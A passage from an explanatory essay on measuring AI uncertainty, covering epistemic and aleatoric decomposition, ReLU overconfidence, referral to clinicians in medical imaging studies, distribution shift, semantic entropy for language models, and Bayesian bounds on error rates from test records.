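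The source of the uncertainty does matter if the person can ask for a review. Suppose, as before, that a review adds a loss of 1 and a mistake adds a loss of 100, so following the AI has an expected loss of 50. If every model gives 50% because the scan itself is ambiguous, a reviewer looking at the same scan will also be wrong about half the time. The expected loss of a review is then 51, and the person would do better to order a different test. If half the models give 99% and half give 1%, the AI may simply lack training on this kind of scan. A specialist who has seen many of them might be wrong only 10% of the time, which brings the expected loss of a review down to 11. Mutual information is therefore a clue to whether somebody else could do better, although it doesn't change the AI's chance of error.

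Disagreement among the sampled models also indicates whether more data would help. Osband and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If every sampled model gives 50% for "rabbit", hearing one person's answer leaves the forecast for the next person at 50%. If half the models give 99% for "rabbit" and half give 1%, hearing one person say "rabbit" raises the forecast for the next person to about 98%. The researchers prove that a system can forecast single cases almost perfectly and still do no better than random guessing in some decisions that depend on several cases together.

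When the answer is a number, variance can replace entropy. The average of the models' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their mean predictions is the epistemic part. Ancell and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on 10,000 artificial images to estimate the brightness of an event against a noisy background. Half the images contained no event. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest for images with a faint event or none, because noise hides the brightness. Epistemic uncertainty was low for those images, since the network had seen many like them, and highest for moderately bright events, which looked very different depending on where they appeared in the image.

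### Objections to the split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but reject this interpretation. They consider someone who knows nothing about the probability of a "yes" and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. All of this person's uncertainty should be epistemic, yet mutual information is only 0.28 bits and expected entropy is 0.72. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when belief is split equally between "certainly yes" and "certainly no", even though someone with that belief knows much more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. A low value may therefore mean only that the models make similarly uncertain predictions.

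The aleatoric part has a related problem, because the model estimates the randomness itself and may know very little. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The images stayed the same, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should not have fallen as they added training data, but it did in three of four set-ups.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues more generally that expected entropy only estimates how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information only estimates how much that data would remove. Both estimates can be far off, even in a very simple model with exact Bayesian updating, because they depend on the model's predictions of future data. Mutual information is still useful for choosing which cases to label next. The paper suggests this is because mutual information tracks how much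 the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters better than it tracks the eventual fall in uncertainty.

Using only a few models distorts the split further. Suppose four networks in an ensemble of five give an answer 100% and the fifth gives it 90%. The average forecast is 98%, with a predictive entropy of 0.141 bits. Expected entropy accounts for 0.094 of this and mutual information for 0.048. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two possible answers, no other set of five forecasts with the same predictive entropy has a lower expected entropy. So at most about a third of this uncertainty can appear as epistemic, whatever its real source. An ensemble of 50 does not have this limit at the same average forecast. If 49 networks gave the answer 100% and one gave it 0%, the average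 would still be 98%, but all the uncertainty would count as epistemic.

This limit matters more for large networks, which tend to make more confident predictions. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell, to around 20% for the largest. They say the limit explains only part of the fall. An epistemic uncertainty figure from a small ensemble isn't comparable with one from a larger ensemble or a different network.

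Researchers have proposed replacements, but none is clearly best. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies the variance split to each possible answer separately, which avoids some of the odd behaviour of mutual information. But someone who treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely still gets an epistemic share of only one-third. Another option is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of models. This average is about 3.2 bits when half the models give 99% and half give 1%. It grows without limit as the models approach certainty, so one extreme model can dominate the result. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues set out nine measures that differ in the model used to make the forecast and in what stands in for the unknown truth.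 They recommend choosing a measure that matches the model in use.

### Why ordinary networks become more confident far from their data

A Gaussian process becomes less certain as it moves away from its data, but many ordinary neural networks become more certain. This happens because of the ReLU, a common component that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and its scores change linearly within each one. Moving outwards from the origin in one direction eventually leads into a region that never ends. From there, the gap between the leading score and the others generally keeps growing, which makes the network more certain.

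*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, a network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction. For two possible answers, the network converts the gap z between their scores into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). If the gap is twice the distance d from the origin, confidence is 88% at a distance of 1, 98% at 2 and almost exactly 100% at 10, even if the network has never seen a similar input. A common correction called temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant, but the scores still grow without limit, so confidence still approaches 100% at a greater distance. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since confidence on these inputs is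 high.

Kristiadi and colleagues show that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights prevents this for networks with two possible answers. The gap between the scores is now uncertain, with mean m and variance v, and the confidence after averaging is approximately

sigmoid(|m| ÷ √(1 + πv/8)).

The mean gap is m = μ·φ, where μ holds the average weights and φ holds the features. The variance is v = φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. Doubling the features doubles m but quadruples v. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to distance, so m grows linearly and v quadratically. The square root of v then grows at the same rate as m, so the ratio of m to √v levels off. The table uses m = 2d and v = 4d², where d is the distance from the data.

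| Distance d | Ordinary network's confidence | Confidence with a Gaussian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 78% |
| 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 83% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 83% |

For inputs very far from the training data, each sampled set of weights still gives one answer a probability of nearly 100%, but the samples don't all favour the same one. In this example about 84% of them favour the leading answer, close to the 83% from the approximate formula. The correction doesn't change the recommended answer, because m = 0 gives 50% with or without it.

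However, the limit can be well above 50%, and in the example confidence rises towards it. A wider Gaussian would lower the limit but also lower confidence on familiar cases. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) later removed this weakness in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator then grows faster than m, so confidence falls to 50%, or to an equal share for each answer if there are more than two.

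In the original experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of CIFAR-10 photograph and tested it on random noise multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's average confidence was 98.9%, and the last-layer Laplace approximation reduced it to 50.6%. Average confidence on normal test photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. They had used random noise to choose the width of the prior, so the method was already tuned for this kind of input. The proof covers only problems with two possible answers, and the method failed on one of the larger problems. For a network that recognised the ten handwritten digits, average confidence on extreme noise was still 99.9%, while an approximation covering every layer, which needs more computation, reduced it to 55.6%.

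Unfamiliar cases are usually less extreme than this. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph can be infinitely far from the others. A scan of a rare disease may differ only slightly from a normal one. If the earlier layers give the two scans similar features, a Gaussian on the last layer will assign them similar uncertainty, and the AI may report high confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

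## Does high uncertainty mark the cases the AI gets wrong?

On cases similar to its training data, an AI's most uncertain answers are usually the most likely to be wrong. On unfamiliar cases, uncertainty is a weaker sign of error, and in one test the answers an AI was most confident about were no more accurate than the rest. Language models pose another difficulty because they can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks.

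### Referral curves

The standard test uses cases whose correct answers are known. A researcher sorts them by the AI's uncertainty, refers the most uncertain ones to a person, and measures the AI's accuracy on the rest. Plotting that accuracy against the share of cases referred gives a referral curve. The curve rises if the AI's uncertainty marks its errors and stays flat if the two are unrelated.

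In the running example, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 41 of them on the 100 unfamiliar cases. The table shows its accuracy on the cases that aren't referred, under three ways of choosing which cases to refer. In the middle column, the AI is more uncertain about every unfamiliar case than about any familiar one, but its uncertainty doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

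| Share referred | Random choice | Unfamiliar cases first | All errors first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

A clinic can use a curve like the one in the middle column to decide how many cases to refer. Referring the first 10% is worthwhile, but referring the next 10% adds work without making the AI's remaining answers more accurate.

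The curve leaves out what happens to the referred cases, so it is the same however accurate the reviewer is. After referring the 100 unfamiliar cases, the AI still makes 9 errors on the familiar ones. A perfect reviewer would add no errors, but the reviewer who is wrong on 45% of unfamiliar cases would add 45, for a total of 54, which is more than the AI makes alone.

Nobody will check the 9 remaining errors, because the AI was confident about them, and the 99% accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed tumours. A clinic also has to set its uncertainty threshold in advance, because it can't rank patients who haven't arrived yet. If the mix of patients then changes, the clinic may refer far more cases than its staff can handle, or far fewer than it should.

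### Evidence from medicine

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) reported an early large test in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, and tested it on 53,576 eye photographs. They used Monte Carlo dropout and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the sampled predictions. The network was right on about 87% of photographs. Referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, while referring a random 20% left it at about 87%.

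That gain is real but limited. An accuracy of 87% means 13 errors per 100 photographs. Referring a fifth of them leaves 80, and an accuracy of 90% on those means 8 errors. Referral therefore removed about 5 of the 13 errors and left about 8 among the answers that nobody would check.

Leibig and colleagues also found that the photographs the network was most uncertain about came mainly from eyes close to the boundary between healthy and diseased. At one threshold, patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye accounted for nearly 20% of the referred photographs but only about 8% of those the network kept. Borderline eyes are sensible cases to refer, but a specialist may find them hard too.

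The study concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary, because an ordinary network's own probabilities did worse than random referral on one of its tasks. Later evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) compared many methods using a larger network. On photographs from the same source as the training data, most of the benefit was available without any Bayesian method. Referring the most uncertain half raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 88.6% to 95.9%. Monte Carlo dropout did somewhat better, rising from 90.9% to 97.4%, as did an ensemble of three networks, which rose from 90.3% to 97.2%.

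In *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) used laboratory results and vital signs from intensive care to train a Bayesian network to predict which patients would die in hospital. The most uncertain 20% of patients contributed about 20 times as much loss as the most certain 20%.

That ratio overstates how well uncertainty identifies mistakes. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, and predictions that vary widely can't average close to 0% or 100%. If the sampled probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average must lie between 20% and 80%. Even a correct prediction then has a loss of at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22, so some of the extra loss on uncertain patients comes from the spread itself. Better evidence is that the model ranked patients by risk almost perfectly within the fifth it was most certain about. A different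 kind of model, based on decision trees, that Ruhe and colleagues had trained on the same records also did worse on the patients this model was more uncertain about. The uncertainty apparently reflected which patients were hard to predict, and not just the weaknesses of one network.

Developers can also train a network to be uncertain about its mistakes. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*, added a penalty during training for confident wrong answers and for uncertain right ones. They tested it on 8,483 chest X-rays showing pneumonia, COVID-19 or no disease. Without the penalty, wrong answers had an average entropy 0.26 higher than right ones. The penalty widened the gap to 0.45, and a temperature correction after training widened it to 0.58. Accuracy rose from 95% to 97%.

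Another measure was the share of each system's answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. It rose from 0.43 to 0.95, but a network with 97% accuracy could score 0.97 by calling every answer certain, without flagging any errors. On a smaller set of eye photographs, the penalty lowered uncertainty for both right and wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed slightly, from 0.51 to 0.46.

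### Learning when a clinician would do better

Referring the most uncertain cases assumes that the clinician will do better on them. A system can instead learn from past cases which ones the clinician is likely to handle better. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) combines this approach with uncertainty estimates. When detecting fluid around the lungs, its system referred 36% of patients, while a similar system without uncertainty estimates had to refer 69% to reach the same F1 score. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right.

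The best-known system of this kind is CoDoC, from Google and its research lab DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it to work with an existing diagnostic AI without changing it (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate, for every possible score, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right.

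If the AI was right on 70% of past cases scoring about 0.4 and clinicians were right on 85%, CoDoC would refer a new case with that score to a clinician. It would accept the AI's answer for a case scoring about 0.05 if the AI was right on 99% of past cases near that score and clinicians on 97%. The real calculation also weighs missed disease against false alarms. Because a set of past scans may contain few cancers, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that one unusual case doesn't determine the referral rule for its score.

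The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In England, two people normally read each scan, with a further opinion if necessary.

| System | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, referring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

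CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Although it had no information about age, it sent more of the women over 70 to human readers, and the AI raised more false alarms than the readers in this group. The confidence score therefore helped to identify a group in which the AI was prone to error. However, the test was a simulation based on old records, so the readers had judged each scan as part of their normal work. They might perform differently if they were given only the cases that an AI found difficult.

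Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC on a US population that the diagnostic AI had not been trained on. CoDoC's cancer detection rate was 6.9 percentage points higher than the radiologists', with less than half as many human readings. But the researchers had first fitted its referral rule to 8,783 local cases, including 139 with cancer, so a hospital without such records couldn't expect the same result.

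Tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh gave a less favourable result. CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, but not the two most accurate. To test whether a better referral rule would help these two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores to be referred and fitted those ranges directly to the test cases, which gave CoDoC an unfair advantage. Performance still barely improved. The radiologists were not much better than the AI in any range of these two systems' confidence scores, so no rule based on confidence alone could have helped.

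Referral works best when the AI and the clinician have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

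### Unfamiliar cases

The cases an AI is used on usually differ from those it was trained on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the main methods for estimating uncertainty on photographs, news articles and advertising data, making the test cases progressively less like the training data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. As the distortion grew, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method.

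Good calibration on familiar data didn't carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on ordinary test photographs but badly miscalibrated on strongly distorted ones. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities for shifted cases than no correction did. Ensembles did best in most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on larger problems. A method's success on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a hospital.

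Band and colleagues studied a more realistic change. They trained networks on eye photographs from the United States and tested them on 2,929 photographs from India, taken with different equipment. The table gives accuracy on all the Indian photographs and on the ones to which each method assigned the lowest uncertainty.

| Method | All cases | Most confident 50% | Most confident 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
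| Single network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Variational inference | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

The single network was wrong on 14.6% of the photographs it was most confident about and about 13.5% of the rest. Referring the 70% of patients it was least confident about would therefore have slightly raised the error rate among its remaining answers. Variational inference had the lowest overall accuracy of the four methods but the most useful uncertainty.

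A hospital that checked only overall performance could easily have missed the problem. One common measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The single network's AUC was 92.2% on the Indian photographs, higher than its 87.4% on the American ones, so it would have seemed ready for use in India. But among the 30% of Indian photographs it was most confident about, its AUC was only 55.4%, little better than guessing, so its confidence could no longer be used to identify the safe answers.

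The ranking of methods changed again when Band and colleagues trained networks only on eyes with moderate disease or less and tested them on severe disease. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy on the severe cases it kept after referring about half. Variational inference, which had worked well on the Indian photographs, was now among the methods that missed severe disease with high confidence. A method chosen for its results on one of these tests could therefore have been unsafe on the other.

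Some tests measure only whether the AI becomes more uncertain about unfamiliar cases, not whether its answers are wrong. Ruhe and colleagues trained an intensive-care model without data on newborns and found that it was about 230% more uncertain about them on average. Uncertainty therefore seemed able to warn doctors about unusual patients.

A later test involving the same company, Pacmed, was much less encouraging. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tried many methods on two collections of intensive-care records. They removed one group of patients at a time from the training data, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and checked whether uncertainty could pick them out later. The methods detected only newborns, who differed most from the other patients. A doctor therefore couldn't rely on the uncertainty display to warn that a patient was unlike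 those in the training data, though missing an unfamiliar group isn't always dangerous, because the AI may still predict well for it.

Ulmer and colleagues also corrupted the records by multiplying one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the networks became more confident as the values became more extreme, as the analysis of ReLU networks predicts. One exception was the variational method that Ruhe and colleagues used, but in this study it was far worse than the other methods at predicting deaths.

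A separate model can screen for unfamiliar inputs directly. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unlike the training data. When Leibig and colleagues gave their retinopathy network everyday photographs that weren't of eyes, its uncertainty often overlapped with its uncertainty about real eyes. An autoencoder clearly separated these photographs from the eye images. However, Ulmer and colleagues found that an autoencoder also had trouble detecting most of their patient groups, so this method works better for unrelated images than for unusual patients.

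Newer training methods have not solved the problem either. Xu and colleagues tested their chest X-ray system on 8,500 images of other lung conditions, such as collapsed lungs. The system could only answer healthy, pneumonia or COVID-19, so ideally it would have been highly uncertain about every one of these images. A randomly chosen image of an unfamiliar condition received higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one 74.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure could overstate or understate how well uncertainty identifies unfamiliar conditions, because the healthy, pneumonia and COVID-19 images came from different collections, and the network may have learned to recognise the collections as well as the diseases.

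### Why full Bayesian averaging can do worse than one network

Averaging over the whole posterior can be less accurate on unfamiliar cases than using a single network, although it ought to help because the posterior includes many networks that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that approximates the posterior closely. The Bayesian average beat a single conventionally trained network by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right on 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

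The cause is easiest to see in a collection of handwritten digits called MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every image. A black pixel has the value 0. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on a corner pixel is always multiplied by 0. It has no effect on any training prediction, and the data therefore contain no information about it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule leaves this one exactly as it was:

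p(w | D) = p(w).

Conventional training with a penalty on large weights does something different. Since the weight contributes nothing, the penalty pushes it to 0.

Now suppose noise turns the corner pixels grey. The single network multiplies them by 0, so they don't affect its output. Each network sampled for the Bayesian average multiplies them by random weights from the prior. If 100 such pixels have a value of 0.5 and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit receives a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5.

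Averaging many networks doesn't cancel the disturbance, because a ReLU unit turns negative inputs into 0. If a unit's input would be 0 without the disturbance, positive disturbances raise its output and negative ones leave it at 0. The average output is then about 0.2 instead of 0, and later layers use that incorrect value as input. In a linear model, the positive and negative disturbances would cancel in the average prediction.

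Pixels don't have to be constant for this to happen. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in training. Their combined contribution to a unit is

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)(w₁ + w₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂)(w₁ − w₂).

If two pixels are always equal in training, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. With independent Gaussian priors of equal width on the weights, the difference keeps its full prior spread. When noise makes the pixels differ, that random difference affects the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues prove this result more generally, for any fixed linear relationship among the inputs. It explains why noise, which breaks such relationships, did more damage in their experiments than rotating or shifting an image.

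It also explains why cruder methods, such as deep ensembles, can be safer. Conventional training pushes the unused weights in each of the ensemble's networks towards 0. When fog was added to the handwritten digits, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble was still right more than 90% of the time.

These results concern only accuracy, but users also need to know which recommendations to doubt. The random weights should make the sampled networks disagree, and that disagreement might be a useful warning even if the Bayesian average is wrong more often than a single network. The warning would be of little use to a clinic, however, if the clinic had to refer most of the cases that a single network could have handled correctly.

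Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that lets the weights vary little in directions where the training inputs didn't vary. If Σ is the covariance of the inputs, the first layer's weights have a prior covariance of αΣ + εI, where α sets the overall scale, ε is a small number and I is the identity matrix. The weight on a corner pixel that never varied then has a prior variance of only ε. This prior improved accuracy on most kinds of shift and made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles, but a single network was still better on photographs with altered contrast. The experiments used fairly small networks because the sampling method is slow.

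A Bayesian model can fail in the opposite way if none of the possibilities it includes is close to the truth. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Suppose someone models the AI in the running example as having a single error rate for all cases. After 10,000 cases and 500 errors, the posterior is centred near 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The person seems to know the error rate precisely, but the AI is still wrong on 41% of unfamiliar cases. More data of the same kind will narrow the posterior further around 5%, but it can't reveal the error region because the model has no way to represent one. The person has to compare error rates across different kinds of case and, if they differ, build a model that allows for the difference.

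### Uncertainty in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, but the probability of a sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence is true, because the model can state the same fact in many ways and the probability is split among the wordings. Semantic entropy corrects for this by measuring uncertainty about meaning. A program samples several answers to the same question from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy across the groups.

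Suppose someone asks for the usual dose of a drug and gets ten answers, all worded differently. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If six of the answers mean 50 mg and four mean 100 mg, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten mean 50 mg, the semantic entropy is zero. High semantic entropy is a good reason to check the dose, since at most one of the conflicting answers can be right.

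An uncertainty of zero is harder to interpret. The model may have learned the correct dose, or it may have learned the wrong one from a mistake repeated across its training data. Repeated sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, so it can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistently correct answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that ten samples all contain it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Taking a thousand samples would estimate the 95% more precisely but wouldn't help identify the correct dose.

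The samples all come from one set of weights, so they show only the randomness in that network's answers. They leave out epistemic uncertainty, which depends on how other networks that fit the data would answer.

A consistency check misses errors that the model repeats every time, so the remaining risk depends on how common those errors are. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and gives the same wrong answer every time on 10 of them. The check flags the other 10 errors, along with 8 of the 80 right answers. Of the 82 answers that pass, 10 are wrong, so the chance of error falls from 20% to about 12%. That reduction may be useful for a trivia question, but a 12% chance of error is far too high for a prescription.

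Bayesian low-rank fine-tuning is meant to restore the missing variation between networks. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 correction has only 65,536 numbers. That makes it practical to approximate a posterior over the corrections, draw several of them and compare the resulting answers. But every sampled network is a variation on the same original model, so if that model gives a wrong answer high probability and the fine-tuning data don't contradict it, the samples will probably all repeat the error. The last-layer methods for image networks have the same weakness.

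Users can also ask a language model how confident it is. This takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, but the stated figure is itself generated text and needs testing like any other prediction. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in models' decisions to act or refer, which is a reason for caution. Signs of hesitation in the written reasoning may be more informative than the final percentage. In Fedorova and colleagues' example, they helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

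The most practical way for a model to express uncertainty is to decline to answer. A tester can measure this by counting how often, among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it guessed instead of declining.

A low guessing rate doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more trustworthy, because the rate leaves out the questions it answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the other 20. If those guesses are all wrong, 12 of its 92 answers are wrong, or roughly 13%. A second model answers only 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the other 70, so 7 of its 37 answers are wrong, or roughly 19%. The second model declines far more often, but its answers are more likely to be wrong. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero but would be useless.

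An independent opinion can catch consistent errors that repeated sampling can't. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) compared doctors' initial diagnoses of 200 hospital cases with those of a language model fine-tuned to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain. The model disagreed with 28 of the doctors' 38 wrong diagnoses but only 14 of their 162 right ones. The doctor was wrong in 67% of the cases where the two disagreed and 6% of those where they agreed. The disagreement exposed the doctors' errors, not the model's. It also couldn't expose errors that both made, as in the other 10 wrong diagnoses, where the model agreed with the doctor.

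## How much evidence justifies trust when one failure could be catastrophic?

An AI can be confidently wrong, so a hospital or firm also needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI's own uncertainty. It can check a sample of the AI's answers and estimate the error rate, even if the maker reveals nothing about the system's design. However, a record with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks, especially about rare kinds of case and very low error rates.

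### Inferring an error rate from a record

Suppose a tester checks n answers and finds k of them wrong. Let θ be the unknown error rate. If the cases are independent once θ is fixed, the probability of this record is proportional to

θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k).

The usual prior for an error rate is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

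θ^(a+k−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+n−k−1).

If the prior for the AI's error rate is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after k errors in n answers the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Each error adds 1 to a, and each right answer adds 1 to b. The posterior mean, (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n), is also the chance that the next answer is wrong. Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model.

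Setting a = b = 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the tester then finds no errors in n cases, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n, and the probability that the error rate exceeds some value ε is

P(θ > ε) = (1 − ε)^(n+1).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives an upper bound that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below.

| Cases checked, no errors | Chance that the next answer is wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
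|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 24% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.010% |

The bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many cases. Eight cases without an error would bring the chance of error below the 11% threshold in the running example. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or about 47,000 cases with one error.

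The prior also matters a good deal when the record is clean. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, sets a = b = ½, which gives more weight to failure rates close to 0 or 100%. Without any new evidence, it lowers the upper bound after 50 clean cases from 5.7% to just under 4%. All these figures assume that the tester knows the right answers, that the AI doesn't change, and that future cases resemble the tested ones.

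### Testing each region separately

Suppose the AI gets all of 1,000 test cases right, but only ten of them come from a rare region. The same formula gives a much looser bound on the AI's failure rate in that region than on its overall failure rate.

| Cases | Number checked | Errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| Common regions | 990 | 0 | 0.30% |
| Rare region | 10 | 0 | 24% |

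The error rate on rare cases can be well above 0.3% even when the pooled figure is below it, and a buyer who sees only the pooled figure might miss this. An AI that was wrong on 20% of rare cases would still get ten out of ten right about 11% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 regions, a tester would need about 600,000 cases without an error, or 30,000 in each region. If one region accounts for 1% of cases, a tester sampling at random would have to go through about 3 million cases to collect 30,000 from that region.

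Judging each region only by its own test results wastes information, because an AI that does well in most regions will probably do fairly well in the next. A hierarchical prior uses this information by treating the regions' error rates as draws from a common distribution, estimated from all the regions together. This moves the estimates for thinly tested regions towards the overall pattern and hardly changes those for well-tested regions.

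For example, suppose the error rates in other regions follow a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 49, which has a mean of 2%. With this prior for the rare region, ten clean cases give an upper bound of about 5% instead of 24%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends this kind of model when some tasks in a test have far fewer questions than others. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) used a related method that combined each subgroup's own results with a regression's prediction. The combination was consistently more precise than either alone, and for large subgroups it agreed with the subgroup's own results.

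However, sharing data can hide an error region. Suppose the AI gets four of the ten rare cases wrong. A uniform prior gives an estimated error rate of 5/12, or 42%. The shared prior gives 5/60, or 8.3%, so a person using the 11% threshold would follow the AI in a region where it has been wrong four times out of ten. A full hierarchical model would estimate how much the regions differ and share less data between them if they differed a lot. It can still go wrong when one region is an exception among many similar ones, as error regions tend to be.

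Medical statisticians also have to decide when results from one group should count as evidence about another. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) reanalysed a trial of a cancer drug in ten kinds of sarcoma, where some groups had nearly 30 patients and one had only two. A standard hierarchical model pools all ten, which can distort the results for some of them. Two newer methods sort the groups into clusters first, but one put osteosarcoma, where 5 of 26 patients had responded, with the high-response cancers and the other put it with the low-response ones. When the stakes are high, it is safer to count an AI's clean results in one area as evidence about another only if there is some independent reason to expect the two areas to be alike.

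### Choosing which cases to check

Checking an answer often takes an expert, so few testers can check thousands of cases in every region. Active assessment uses the results so far to decide which case to check next. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, give each region a Beta distribution over its error rate. To find the region with the highest error rate, their algorithm uses Thompson sampling. It draws one random error rate from each region's distribution and picks the region with the highest draw. An expert then labels a case from that region, and the algorithm updates the region's distribution before drawing again.

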